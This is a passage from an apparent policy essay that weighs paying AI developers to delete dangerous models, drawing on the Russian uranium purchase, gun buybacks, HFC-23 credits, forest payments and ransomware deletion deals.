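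The price of enrichment caused a separate dispute. In 1996 USEC had agreed to prices for 1997 to 2001 that rose with inflation, reaching about $90 per SWU. Market prices fell in 1999, and USEC, by then a private company, considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. Officials interviewed possible replacements, and USEC dropped the demand. Timbie describes a formal procedure for replacing the company, but GAO found that the committee in charge had no contingency plan. In 2002 both governments approved a formula that set the price at a discount to market prices averaged over three years. The formula also allowed adjustments so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013.

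Outsiders could interrupt the deal. Noga, a Swiss company, had won a judgment against Russia over an unrelated trade contract, and in 2000 it went to court in New York and Kentucky to collect. Russia stopped shipping because it feared losing the payments for the uranium. President Clinton issued an executive order to protect the payments, and deliveries resumed.

The American nuclear fuel industry bore much of the remaining cost. USEC closed its Ohio enrichment plant in 2001 and its Kentucky plant in 2013, shortly before going bankrupt. By 2022 Russia supplied about a quarter of the fuel in American reactors. The purchase probably contributed to this reliance on Russia by making new plants less profitable, but USEC's plants used inefficient technology from the 1940s and 1950s and were already struggling to compete.

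### What the inspectors could measure

The main fraud to guard against was substitution, in which Russia could have made new LEU in its civilian plants, sold it as diluted weapons uranium and kept the HEU. On Timbie's figures, faking a year's deliveries would have taken an extra 1.5 million SWU of enrichment and 9,100 tonnes of natural uranium. At the prices Russia was receiving, these were worth about $370 million, or roughly half its yearly income of about $700 million. Russia's own costs may have been lower, but keeping the HEU would still have been expensive, whereas keeping a copy of a model file costs almost nothing.

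GAO's *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999) describes the checks on this purchase. American monitors first visited a Russian plant in February 1996, eight months after deliveries began. About a third of the low-enriched uranium that Russia had shipped by the end of 1998 left before the checks were in place at every plant. American officials accepted this because they wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly.

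In October 1996 Russia agreed to stricter inspections in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. By February 1998 it had put 95 percent of the inspection measures into effect, according to the Department of Energy. The United States would have owed the money later anyway, so paying early was a cheap way to get its inspectors more access.

The monitors could visit each plant up to six times a year, for up to five days each time, with 30 working days' notice. At one plant they had a permanent office and could go in daily. They watched workers cut up the metal, put seals on containers, and copied the accounting records. They could also use portable American instruments to check whether uranium was weapons-grade, although Russian technicians had to operate them while the Americans watched.

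The best equipment monitored the mixing directly. Instruments on the outside of the pipes exposed the gas to radiation and recorded its response, which showed both the enrichment level and the rate of flow. They continuously measured the HEU, the blendstock and the product, so monitors could check whether the three sets of readings were consistent. The flow measurements were accurate only to within 20 percent. One of the three mixing plants had this equipment by 1999, though not yet in routine use, and a second had it by 2004. The inspection effort cost the United States about $44 million in total from 1994 to 1998, roughly 5 percent of what USEC had paid Russia by April 1999.

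These checks gave the buyer good evidence that Russia was diluting HEU, but not that the HEU had come from warheads. GAO's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993) reported that Russia had already refused to let the United States take a direct part in dismantling the warheads. The weapon components arrived at the processing plants in sealed containers. In 1998 the Americans asked for more access to the dismantling, but they had made no progress by the following year. Timbie's list of the checks in use in 2004 doesn't include any access to the dismantling.

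The United States also never verified how much HEU Russia had left. In the 1990s American analysts estimated that Russia had made about 1,400 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and still had 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994. A 10 percent error in the second figure would equal a quarter of the purchase. But the United States could accept this uncertainty because each tonne Russia diluted and shipped reduced its stockpile, whatever the total.

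### Plutonium had no paying market

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Each would mainly turn its own plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, and use it in reactors, rather than sell it to the other country. This blending gives less protection than diluting weapons uranium, because plutonium can be chemically separated from uranium, while uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element and can't be separated chemically.

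The fuel was also expensive to make. The United States began building a plant for it in South Carolina in 2007. By 2018 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the plant and processing the plutonium would cost another $49 billion, or about $1.45 billion per tonne. The Russian HEU, by comparison, was expected to earn about $24 million per tonne. The government abandoned the plant because diluting the plutonium with other material and burying it in New Mexico would cost less, about $20 billion.

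Russia suspended the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in October 2016, largely because the United States had changed its disposal method without Russian consent. In October 2025, President Putin signed a law formally ending Russia's participation, according to *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), a note by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The panel argues that the agreement was never in force because Russia never officially published its ratification law, though according to other accounts it took effect in July 2011. A 2016 Russian decree banning military use of the plutonium still seems to apply.

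In May 2025 President Trump changed US plans again by ordering a halt to most of the dilution and burial. In May 2026 the Department of Energy began negotiating with five companies over whether nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium could be used as fuel for new kinds of reactor or in reactor research (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies would have to pay for the processing plants. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, points out that the country has no mixed-oxide reactors.

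Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, quotes three members of Congress who fear that the transfer would make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to get plutonium. Converting a dangerous material into a commercial product also gives more people access to it, at least until it is used up. Russia diluted its uranium before exporting it, so this risk was much smaller in that case.

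The plutonium agreement had political problems as well as financial ones, so the lack of a market explains at most part of its failure. But each country would have had to keep paying for decades, with little to sell at the end.

### Paying for removal, dismantling and jobs

In 1994, in Project Sapphire, an American team packed up about 600 kilograms of HEU at a factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. By GAO's measure, that was enough for about 24 bombs. The United States compensated Kazakhstan with money and aid. Because the United States took the HEU away before dilution, it didn't have to monitor what Kazakhstan did with the material afterwards.

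The United States also paid for much of the disarmament work through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Blair and Panofsky (2007) put American spending at roughly $1 billion a year over 15 years. The total exceeds the expected price of the uranium, and there was no product to sell to recover the money. The programme improved security at hundreds of nuclear sites and helped Russia deactivate warheads and destroy missiles, bombers and submarines. A buyer who pays for this work doesn't have to agree a price for the weapons, and can often see whether a weapon such as a submarine has been dismantled.

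The programme also helped weapons scientists move into civilian careers. From the mid-1990s, international science centres in Moscow and Kyiv paid them for civilian research to give them less reason to work for a country that wanted a bomb. Scientists who took grants still knew how to make weapons, so the funders had to keep paying to keep them in civilian work. This resembles renting a locked-away model more than buying one, and as with renting, the protection may end when the payments stop.

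### How much the payment changed

Russia needed the money. It included the uranium income in its federal budget, and it stopped deliveries when part of the payment did not arrive. It also had a large surplus of uranium, and during the 1992 negotiations the government decided it could spare 500 tonnes without harming its defences. In the terms used earlier, K was low, because the uranium had little military value to Russia and was expensive to guard.

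Russia is also believed to have stopped making HEU for weapons in 1988, so it was unlikely to produce more just to sell it. And, as with coal, it didn't matter much which 500 tonnes the buyer got, because a bomb-maker could use any of it. AI models differ on both points.

A civil market made the purchase affordable, but diluting HEU is an inefficient way to make fuel. Producing a year's blendstock took about 4 million SWU, and the finished LEU contained only 5.5 million. Timbie concludes that the process makes economic sense only as a way to get rid of weapons material. Without the security benefit, the two governments would have had little reason to spend years changing trade laws and rescuing contracts.

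It is harder to say what would have happened without the money. Russia was already dismantling large numbers of warheads, and the Americans couldn't observe the work, so there is little evidence that the payment caused any extra dismantling. There is a stronger case that it caused the dilution, because Russia had no urgent reason to dilute the uranium at its own expense and could have left it in storage, as it did with much of the rest. The interruptions to deliveries in the 1990s fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a seller may stop deliveries to get a better price even if it would eventually have accepted less.

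If the uranium would otherwise have been stored, the main benefit of the purchase was that nobody could steal those 500 tonnes or put them back into weapons. How much that was worth depends on how likely theft was, and better guards would have removed some of the risk for less money. Newton told the CNDSI Oral History Project that the purchase was the most significant event of the Cold War in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He may be right, but he helped negotiate it, and his employer traded the uranium.

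A later offer, made when Russia needed the money less, did not lead to a second purchase. In 2008 Congress promised Russia 25 percent of the American uranium market after 2013, instead of 20 percent, if it diluted another 300 tonnes of HEU. Zarate cites an estimate that Russia would still have 770 tonnes when the first deal ended. Russian officials had said privately that they regarded this HEU as a strategic resource, partly because it might fuel future reactors. USEC signed a new ten-year contract with Tenex in 2011, but it was for ordinary commercial LEU, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

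## Measured effects of buybacks and payments for abatement

Nobody can measure the effect of paying Russia for its uranium, because there is no comparable case without payment. Gun buybacks, credits for destroying waste gases and payments for keeping forests have involved many more sellers, so researchers could compare places or periods with and without payments. In a trial in Uganda, forest payments roughly halved tree loss. Gun buybacks in American cities had no detectable effect on gun crime. Some chemical plants responded to the credits by producing more of the gas they were being paid to destroy.

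### American cities bought very few guns

Cities and counties run nearly all gun buybacks in the United States, and participation is voluntary. The most thorough study of them is *Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?* by Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2025). They searched news reports and city records and found 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Their main analysis used monthly crime records from 245 police agencies, covering 94 of the buybacks in 43 cities. They compared the change in gun crime after a buyback with the change over the same months in cities without one.

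Ferrazares and colleagues found no drop in gun crime in the year after a buyback, and their results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a drop of more than 1.2 percent. National death records also showed no sign of fewer gun homicides or suicides. Gun crime rose by about 7 percent in the first two months, perhaps because criminals expected fewer victims to be armed. But in a stricter statistical test they also report, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

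The main weakness of this evidence is that the buybacks were tiny. The average buyback collected 14 guns per 10,000 county residents, and the country has about 12,000 guns per 10,000 people, so a buyback in a typical county removed about 0.1 percent of the guns. If gun crime fell in proportion, the drop would be about a tenth of the smallest one the study could rule out. In *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, a review for RAND, Charbonneau (2023) likewise warns that studies could miss real effects because so few guns change hands. The study is good evidence against buybacks of this size, but it doesn't show what would happen if a city bought a fifth of its guns.

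In gun buybacks, cities usually paid between $25 and $450 for a gun, when even a used one could cost more than $500. In the surveys that Ferrazares and colleagues cite, 59 percent of sellers were over 55, more than half had another gun at home, and about a quarter said the one they sold didn't work properly. A buyback in Worcester, Massachusetts, collected 271 guns in 2015, while a single local shop was selling more than 3,100 a year. So at low fixed prices, people mostly sold guns that nobody was likely to use in a crime, and they could spend the money on better ones.

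Boston tried to avoid this in 2006. It paid $200 per gun, asked for proof that sellers lived in the city, and put its collection points in high-crime areas. All 1,019 guns it collected were handguns, and shootings fell by 30 percent over the next four years. But the buyback was part of a larger campaign against gun violence, so it is unclear how much of the fall the buyback caused.

Baltimore held the first American gun buyback in 1974 and paid $50 for any gun. When the city asked for federal money to continue, the responsible agency refused, partly because anyone who could buy a gun for less than $50 could profit by handing it in. Ferrazares and colleagues don't measure how often people did this.

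### Australia combined payment with a ban

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia banned self-loading rifles and pump-action shotguns and compensated owners who handed them in. It collected about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of those in private hands, for about $230 million. It also introduced stricter licensing, a 28-day wait before a purchase and wider registration.

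Researchers have argued about the results of Australia's gun buyback for almost twenty years. *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides* (Duenow and Connelly, 2024), one of the most detailed recent studies, compares Australia with a "synthetic Australia", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match Australia's record before 1996. For gun homicides, the average was about four-fifths Spain and one-fifth Chile. After the reform, Australia had 0.135 fewer gun homicides and 0.299 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people each year than synthetic Australia. Australia's gun homicide rate just before the reform was a little under 0.5 per 100,000. At Australia's current population, the differences equal about 35 homicides and 77 suicides a year. When Duenow and Connelly repeated the calculation for 29 other countries, as if each had introduced the reform, none diverged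 from its synthetic version as much as Australia did.

But non-gun homicides rose by 0.168 per 100,000 compared with the synthetic twin, so the study found no fall in homicides overall. Non-gun suicides jumped and then fell back. Duenow and Connelly consider this evidence of substitution weaker than the evidence on guns, because several countries without the reform showed larger changes in the same test.

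Bartos and colleagues (2019) used the same method with different death records and comparison countries, and found nearly the opposite, with a large fall in total homicides and no clear effect on suicides. *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (Baker and McPhedran, 2007) found a significant change only in gun suicides. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* (Lee and Suardi, 2010) looked for sudden breaks in the trends and found no large effect on homicides or suicides. *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a review by Ramchand and Saunders, concludes that the best evidence is consistent with fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but notes that these were already becoming less common before 1996.

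The disagreement is hard to resolve because Australia is a single case and the parts of its reform took effect together. Even if the reform saved many lives, no study can separate the effect of the payment from that of the ban. The payment may have mattered mainly by making the ban acceptable to gun owners.

Australians kept buying other guns after the reform. According to the University of Sydney's *Gun ownership figures revealed 25 years on from Port Arthur massacre* (2021), they imported well over a million new guns in the next 25 years, and by 2021 the number of registered guns per person was slightly higher than after the buyback. The share of people with a gun licence had fallen by 48 percent, so fewer people owned guns, but each owned more on average. The country had a record 4.1 million guns in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response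 to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Their legal guns included a straight-pull rifle, which a shooter reloads by pulling the bolt straight back. New South Wales tightened restrictions on such rifles only after the attack, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). The state also limited most owners to four guns and began buying the excess.

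Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, together about 1 percent of the state's 1.1 million guns. The first phase pays up to A$1,000 per gun. A second phase in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns, which may bring in some that a low fixed price would miss. It is too early to measure any effect on violence.

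### When credits were worth more than the product

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for Teflon. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for burning HFC-23 instead of releasing it. They sold the credits to buyers in richer countries, who could then emit more. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. The treaty counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

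Let c be the price of a credit, d the cost of destroying enough gas to earn one, and m the cost of producing an extra tonne of HFC-23. A factory gains by producing more waste whenever

11,700 × (c − d) > m

A report from the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, puts the cost of destroying the waste at only 6 or 7 euro cents per credit. If credits sell for €10, the factory earns about €116,000, after that cost, for each tonne of waste it destroys. It would therefore profit from producing extra waste at any cost below €116,000 a tonne, and producing more mostly means running the process less carefully.

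If a factory produces 3 percent as much HFC-23 waste as refrigerant, each tonne of refrigerant leaves 30 kilograms of HFC-23, and destroying it earns 351 credits, worth €3,510. If better engineering halves the waste, the factory loses half of that income. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that buyers would spend €4.7 billion on HFC-23 credits by 2012, although the equipment to destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

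The treaty's rules for developing countries were meant to limit this. They admitted only older plants, tied credits to past output of refrigerant, and gave no credit for waste above 3 percent. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) compared periods when a plant could earn credits with periods when it couldn't, and found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't. The baseline was supposed to represent what a plant would have emitted without the scheme, but plants could raise it by producing more waste, up to the limit. Other changes between the periods could explain the difference, though they would be unlikely to match the crediting rules so closely.

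Russian plants took part under a different section of the treaty. Schneider and Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015) examined every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. All the plants raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by doing so. At least two plants did not increase output of their main product to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015).

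There were only three projects, and no similar plants outside the scheme to compare them with. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying that researchers could point to the facts but couldn't prove fraud. Still, all three projects increased the amounts they destroyed in the same year, 2011, which makes coincidence unlikely.

Few outsiders checked the projects in this part of the treaty. National governments regulated 97 percent of them, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. Russia and Ukraine had far more emission allowances than they needed, so they had little to lose by approving doubtful credits. Many projects, such as putting out fires in Ukrainian coal waste, had already started when their developers heard about the credits, so buyers were paying for some reductions that would have happened anyway.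 They were also paying for others that the plants themselves had made necessary.

The payments also let the plants threaten to release the gas if the money stopped. The European Union decided in 2011 to stop accepting HFC-23 credits from May 2013, and an official at China's state carbon fund warned that plants would then stop burning the gas. China and India later promised to control it by other means. The reductions that countries reported should have cut global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) used measurements of the gas in the air to show that emissions reached a record high in 2018. Either the reported cuts were not fully carried out or some factories were making refrigerant without reporting it.

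### Paying chemical plants to close

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, dealt with similar factories more successfully. It set dates for ending the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Since 1991, richer countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries comply. India and China held out for this money before they joined.

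The fund pays the agreed extra cost of complying, such as new equipment or the lost profits of a plant that closes. It doesn't pay per tonne of pollution avoided, so a factory can't raise its income by polluting more. It also doesn't pay to convert production lines installed after a set date (July 1995 for CFCs), so companies can't profit by building a line just to be paid for giving it up.

China agreed in 1999 to end its CFC production by 2010 in return for $150 million, and closed its last large plants in 2007. Developing countries as a group had ended almost all CFC use by 2010. This record is better than that of any other payment scheme on this scale, but there was no control group. The Montreal Protocol also required these countries to phase out CFCs, and substitutes were available by then, so some of the closures would probably have happened without the payments.

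Some production of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, later resumed. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues used air measurements from remote stations to report that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using the chemical to make insulating foam. China inspected and prosecuted companies, and emissions fell back by 2019. It took about six years to discover the violations, even though CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and laboratories around the world can measure it.

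### A controlled trial in Uganda

The clearest evidence that payment can work comes from western Uganda, where poor households were clearing their own forest for crops and timber. *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in 121 villages there. In 60 villages chosen at random, a local conservation charity offered forest owners about $28 a year for each hectare of forest they left standing, and visited to check. The payments ran for two years, and the other 61 villages received none. The researchers then measured tree cover from satellite images.

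Villages offered payments lost 4.2 percent of their tree cover, compared with 9.1 percent in villages without them, although only about a third of eligible owners signed up. Those owners showed no sign of moving their tree-cutting to nearby land. Because the villages that got the offer were chosen at random, other differences between them and the rest are unlikely to explain the result.

Most of the money still paid for trees that would have survived anyway, since even the unpaid villages kept more than 90 percent of their tree cover. The programme was worthwhile because the payments were small. Jayachandran and colleagues assumed it had only delayed the clearing, and estimated that the delay alone was worth 2.4 times what the programme cost. The main limits are that the programme ran for two years in one region and that owners could cut the trees once the payments stopped.

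In a small randomised trial in Mexico, Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra (2024) tested a way to waste less money on payments for forest conservation. Under the usual contract, landowners choose which parcels of forest to enrol, so they can be paid to protect parcels they never meant to clear. Deforestation was 41 percent lower when owners had to enrol all their forest or none. An AI company that chose which of its models to sell could similarly be paid for models it already planned to retire.

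### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Voluntary or compulsory | Replacement barred | Baseline | Who measured the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US city gun buybacks | Voluntary | No | None in the scheme; researchers used other cities | Outside economists, from police and death records |
| Australian buyback, 1996–97 | Compulsory for banned guns | Only for banned types | None in the scheme; researchers used past trends or other countries | Outside researchers, who disagree |
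| HFC-23 credits | Voluntary | No | Each plant's own output and waste, with limits in some projects | Plants and the auditors they hired; later, outside researchers |
| Montreal Protocol fund | Compulsory under the treaty | Yes, for banned chemicals | Agreed costs, only for production lines older than a set date | Auditors at the plants; independent air measurements |
| Ugandan forest payments | Voluntary | No | Villages chosen at random to go without payment | Researchers, from satellite images |

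Five schemes are too few to tell which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. The Ugandan scheme succeeded even though it was voluntary and did not bar replacement, but a mature forest takes decades to replace, while a gun owner can replace a gun in an afternoon. The HFC-23 credits went wrong where sellers could influence their own baseline, whereas the Ugandan forest owners couldn't change what happened in the villages researchers compared them with.

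### What applies to a few large AI companies

The failure of American gun buybacks is weaker evidence against buying AI models than it might seem. A city that buys 0.1 percent of its guns leaves criminals with almost as many to choose from. If only three companies have a model that can break into well-defended networks, buying one removes a third of the supply, although the company that sold it could train a replacement.

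Australia's list of banned mechanisms left the straight-pull rifle legal, although it could still be used to kill many people quickly. A contract that covers any AI model above a certain score on a hacking test might similarly let the company keep or train one that scores just below it. Australia could later change its list, but a buyer who has already paid would have to negotiate again.

HFC-23 is the closest of these cases to AI, because the sellers were a small number of technically skilled companies that understood their process much better than the buyers did. If a fund paid more for models with more dangerous abilities, a developer might raise the payment by giving its model extra training on hacking or virology. If this training cost $5 million and increased the payment by $100 million, the developer would profit from making its model more dangerous, just as the chemical plants profited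 from creating waste. It could do this even if the fund bought only models from before a certain date, unless the fund had the original test results or some other way to tell that the model had changed.

Basing payments on costs instead of danger, as the Multilateral Fund does, would remove that incentive. But the fund could afford to compensate plants for lost profits because the treaty was already ending their business. An AI company that faces no ban expects much larger profits from its model and would want compensation for all of them. The Australian reform also paid people for things they could no longer legally keep. In both cases, holders sold largely because of the law, and the payment made the law easier to accept.

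The payments in Uganda worked partly because the forest had many small owners. Two-thirds of the eligible owners stayed out, and the villages still lost far fewer trees. Each hectare saved has much the same value whoever owns it, but if two of three AI companies refuse to sell, people who want to misuse a dangerous ability may still be able to get it. A company with one of three dangerous models could also push up the price by holding out, as India and China did to get a fund, while a single forest owner couldn't do so by threatening to clear the land.

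The effect of payments would also be harder to measure. Chance differences largely average out across 121 villages, but random assignment is of little use with only three companies. The buyer would have to use each company's internal plans, which the company controls, to judge what it would have done without the payment. Buyers can inspect a few holders more closely and write a separate contract for each, but they will have little statistical evidence of whether the money changed anything.

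Cheating by a seller may be harder to detect with AI models than with forests or CFC-11. Satellites can photograph a cleared forest, and anyone can sample the air for CFC-11, but a hidden copy of a model gives outsiders nothing comparable to measure. Illegal CFC-11 emissions went unnoticed for years even though they were measurable worldwide, so a few years without a detected violation wouldn't prove that a seller of AI models had kept its promise.

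## Paying for the deletion of stolen data and for software flaws

Companies regularly pay hackers to delete stolen files but can't check whether the hackers did. In 2024 police got into the computers of LockBit, then one of the busiest extortion gangs, and found data belonging to victims who had paid. People who buy secret software flaws have a similar problem, because the seller still knows the secret. But if the buyer makes the software, it can fix the flaw, and then it matters much less who else knows.

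### What the victims got

Ransomware gangs originally encrypted a victim's files and sold the key. Many now copy the files first and also charge for a promise to delete the copies. The victim can try the key but can't check whether the copies were deleted. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that some victims who paid had their data published anyway.

The ransomware group LockBit had attacked more than 2,000 victims and collected over $120 million by February 2024, according to Holyrood's *UK leads international crackdown of major cybercriminal group*. That month an international police operation took over its systems. The National Crime Agency's announcement, *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*, confirmed that some of the data on those systems came from victims who had paid. *LockBit Locked down*, a note by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, adds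 that the gang kept such data on its own servers or on file-sharing sites.

The announcement doesn't give the number of paying victims whose data LockBit kept, or show that LockBit published their files. Many of these victims may have got what they wanted, which was for their data to stay unpublished. But the lack of leaks had misled their advisers. According to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a report by Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, many professionals used to recommend paying LockBit. They thought it had a strong financial reason to keep its word, and they rarely saw a paying victim's data published.

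Change Healthcare, an American company that handles payments between hospitals and insurers, lost a huge amount of medical data in the same month. Andrew Witty, the head of its parent company, later admitted paying a ransom and said the company hadn't got its data back, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*. The thief was an affiliate of a gang called ALPHV or BlackCat, a hacker who used the gang's software in return for a share of the ransom. The reported $22 million went to the gang. *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* describes how ALPHV apparently kept all the money and disappeared, while the affiliate claimed to have four terabytes of data.

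About a month later another gang, RansomHub, threatened to auction the data, and on 15 April it posted patient records, according to LevelBlue's *Behind the scenes of the Change Healthcare ransomware attack cyber gang dispute*. Paubox's *Third of ransom payers face second extortion demand* (2026) reports that Change Healthcare then also paid the affiliate, though IBM's account mentions only one payment.

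PowerSchool, which makes record-keeping software for schools, paid hackers an undisclosed sum after they stole data in December 2024. It received a video of the hackers deleting some of the data, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *More K12 districts are facing hacker ransom demands*. *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*, by the blogger Dissent (2025), notes that the company then told schools it had seen the data being deleted and did not expect it to spread further.

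In May 2025 school districts from North Carolina to Toronto began receiving new demands. According to Cybersecurity Dive, PowerSchool said the extortionists had contacted four districts and seemed to be using data from the original theft. PowerSchool told Education Week (2025) that it had known the hackers might not delete the data but had thought paying was the best way to keep it private.

These failures haven't ended the practice. In May 2026 Instructure, which runs the online teaching system Canvas, made a deal with hackers who had stolen user data. It got the data back along with "shred logs", computer records that supposedly showed the remaining copies had been destroyed. Higher Ed Dive's *Canvas owner reaches 'agreement' with threat actors after data breach* quotes the company admitting that "there is never complete certainty" with criminals. Instructure didn't say whether it had paid,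 though outside experts thought it had.

### Why a video or a log proves so little

A deletion video shows someone erasing one set of files on one machine, and it would look the same whether there were no other copies or twenty. The seller can write a deletion log by hand. The Conti gang showed victims fake files as proof of deletion, according to Bisson (2021), and could then demand more money later. Technical proofs of erasure can give better evidence for a particular machine, but the buyer still has to know which machines to check.

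Even an honest seller may not know where all the copies are. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company, and later said it was deleting the data. By then, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*, a second group had obtained some of it through a mistake by Icarus's operator. Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the second group. The second group claimed that Klue had paid Icarus, but nobody has confirmed this.

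An AI company could have the same problem if someone had stolen its model before the sale. The company might delete every copy it knew about and pass every inspection, but the thief would still have the model. The Change Healthcare case suggests that a buyer also needs binding promises from everyone who has a copy, including those who get none of the money, because a model may be on computers belonging to a cloud provider or a business partner.

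### How often paying fails

The best data on demands after payment come from the Netherlands. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) combined police records with those of an incident response firm to study 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. They found negotiation after payment in 7.6 percent of cases and no evidence that repeated extortion was common. But Paubox describes a survey of 953 companies in which more than a third of those that had paid later faced a second demand.

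Several things could explain the gap. The Dutch records mostly predate the recent shift towards theft without encryption, and many of the attacks in them involved no confirmed theft. The survey relies on companies' own reports. A police file on the original victim could also miss later demands to its customers, like those in the PowerSchool case. But neither figure measures deletion, since a LockBit victim whose files stayed unused on the gang's server would count as a success in both.

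Victims seem to have become more sceptical of promises to delete stolen data. In the Dutch cases, 40 percent of victims paid when hackers had stolen data and 25 percent paid when they hadn't, according to Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?*. Among Coveware's clients, only 19 percent paid in theft-only cases in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. By the second quarter of 2026 this had fallen to 15 percent, the lowest Coveware had recorded. Better backups can't explain the fall, because a backup doesn't stop anyone from publishing a stolen file. Doubts about the promises probably contributed.

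SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's view that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility". Coveware sells help with these incidents, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so both stand to gain if victims distrust criminals. Coveware's figures also cover only its own clients. Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments* warns that figures from different response firms and surveys aren't directly comparable. The police evidence against LockBit doesn't have this problem.

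Some victims still pay large sums for a weak promise that their stolen data will be deleted. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment Coveware reported was $150,000, but a few very large payments, particularly from law firms afraid that their clients' secrets would come out, raised the average to nearly $1.9 million. A government that was frightened enough of an AI model might also pay a large sum for a weak promise.

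### What a criminal's reputation is worth

A gang that breaks its promises makes future victims less willing to pay. Meurs and colleagues note that a gang that makes further demands may lose the trust of the response firms, insurers and negotiators who advise victims. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) includes victims' trust in the attacker as a number in its mathematical model of the bargaining. That number is close to zero if the system for sharing information about attackers' past behaviour works badly.

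Suppose a gang expects 50 more victims to pay $150,000 each, and news of a broken promise would cut this income by a fifth, or $1.5 million. The gang won't publish one victim's files to earn $50,000. But if it quietly keeps a copy and the chance of anyone finding out is only 1 percent, its expected loss is $15,000, so it will keep any copy worth more than that. This is the earlier honesty condition with lost future income as the penalty, and it suggests why LockBit might have kept data without publishing it.

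Reputation also does little to restrain a gang that is about to close, as ALPHV was when it took Change Healthcare's money. Some groups hardly seem to care about their reputation. Krebs on Security (2026) contrasts the older Russian gangs with Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, a loose English-speaking group whose members, according to the security researcher Allison Nixon, lie to and sabotage one another.

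An AI company would probably sell a dangerous model for deletion only once or twice, so it would have little reputation as a seller to protect. Its ordinary customers and investors might still punish it for fraud.

### Buying a flaw from someone who still knows it

Hackers who find an unknown flaw in a program can report it to the program's maker, which may pay them a reward called a bug bounty. Apple's top standard bounty has been $2 million since 2025. Hackers can also sell the flaw to a broker, who usually resells it to governments for spying. The maker wants to repair the flaw, but the broker needs it kept secret so that it stays unrepaired.

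A broker can demand exclusivity, which bars the seller from selling the flaw to anyone else or reporting it to the software's maker. This is hard to enforce because, if the flaw turns up elsewhere, the seller can claim that someone else found it independently, which may well be true. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year.

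Paying in instalments works better because the buyer doesn't have to prove who leaked the secret. Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it bought a flaw in Adobe's Flash software for $45,000 and paid in instalments. A buyer on these terms can stop paying if the software's maker fixes the flaw. A seller who also sells the flaw to several other people makes it more likely to be found and fixed, and so risks losing the remaining instalments.

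Paying in stages works for software flaws because the broker can easily see when a flaw stops working. The buyer of an AI model has no similar way to tell whether the seller has kept a hidden copy, so staged payment would do less to deter the seller from keeping one.

Copies hardly matter in a bug bounty. The software's maker checks the report, pays, and asks the finder to keep the flaw secret until a fix is released, after which the finder can publish everything. The maker has bought information that lets it change the software so that the attack no longer works on updated machines for anyone, including people the maker doesn't know about.

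### Making the copy worthless

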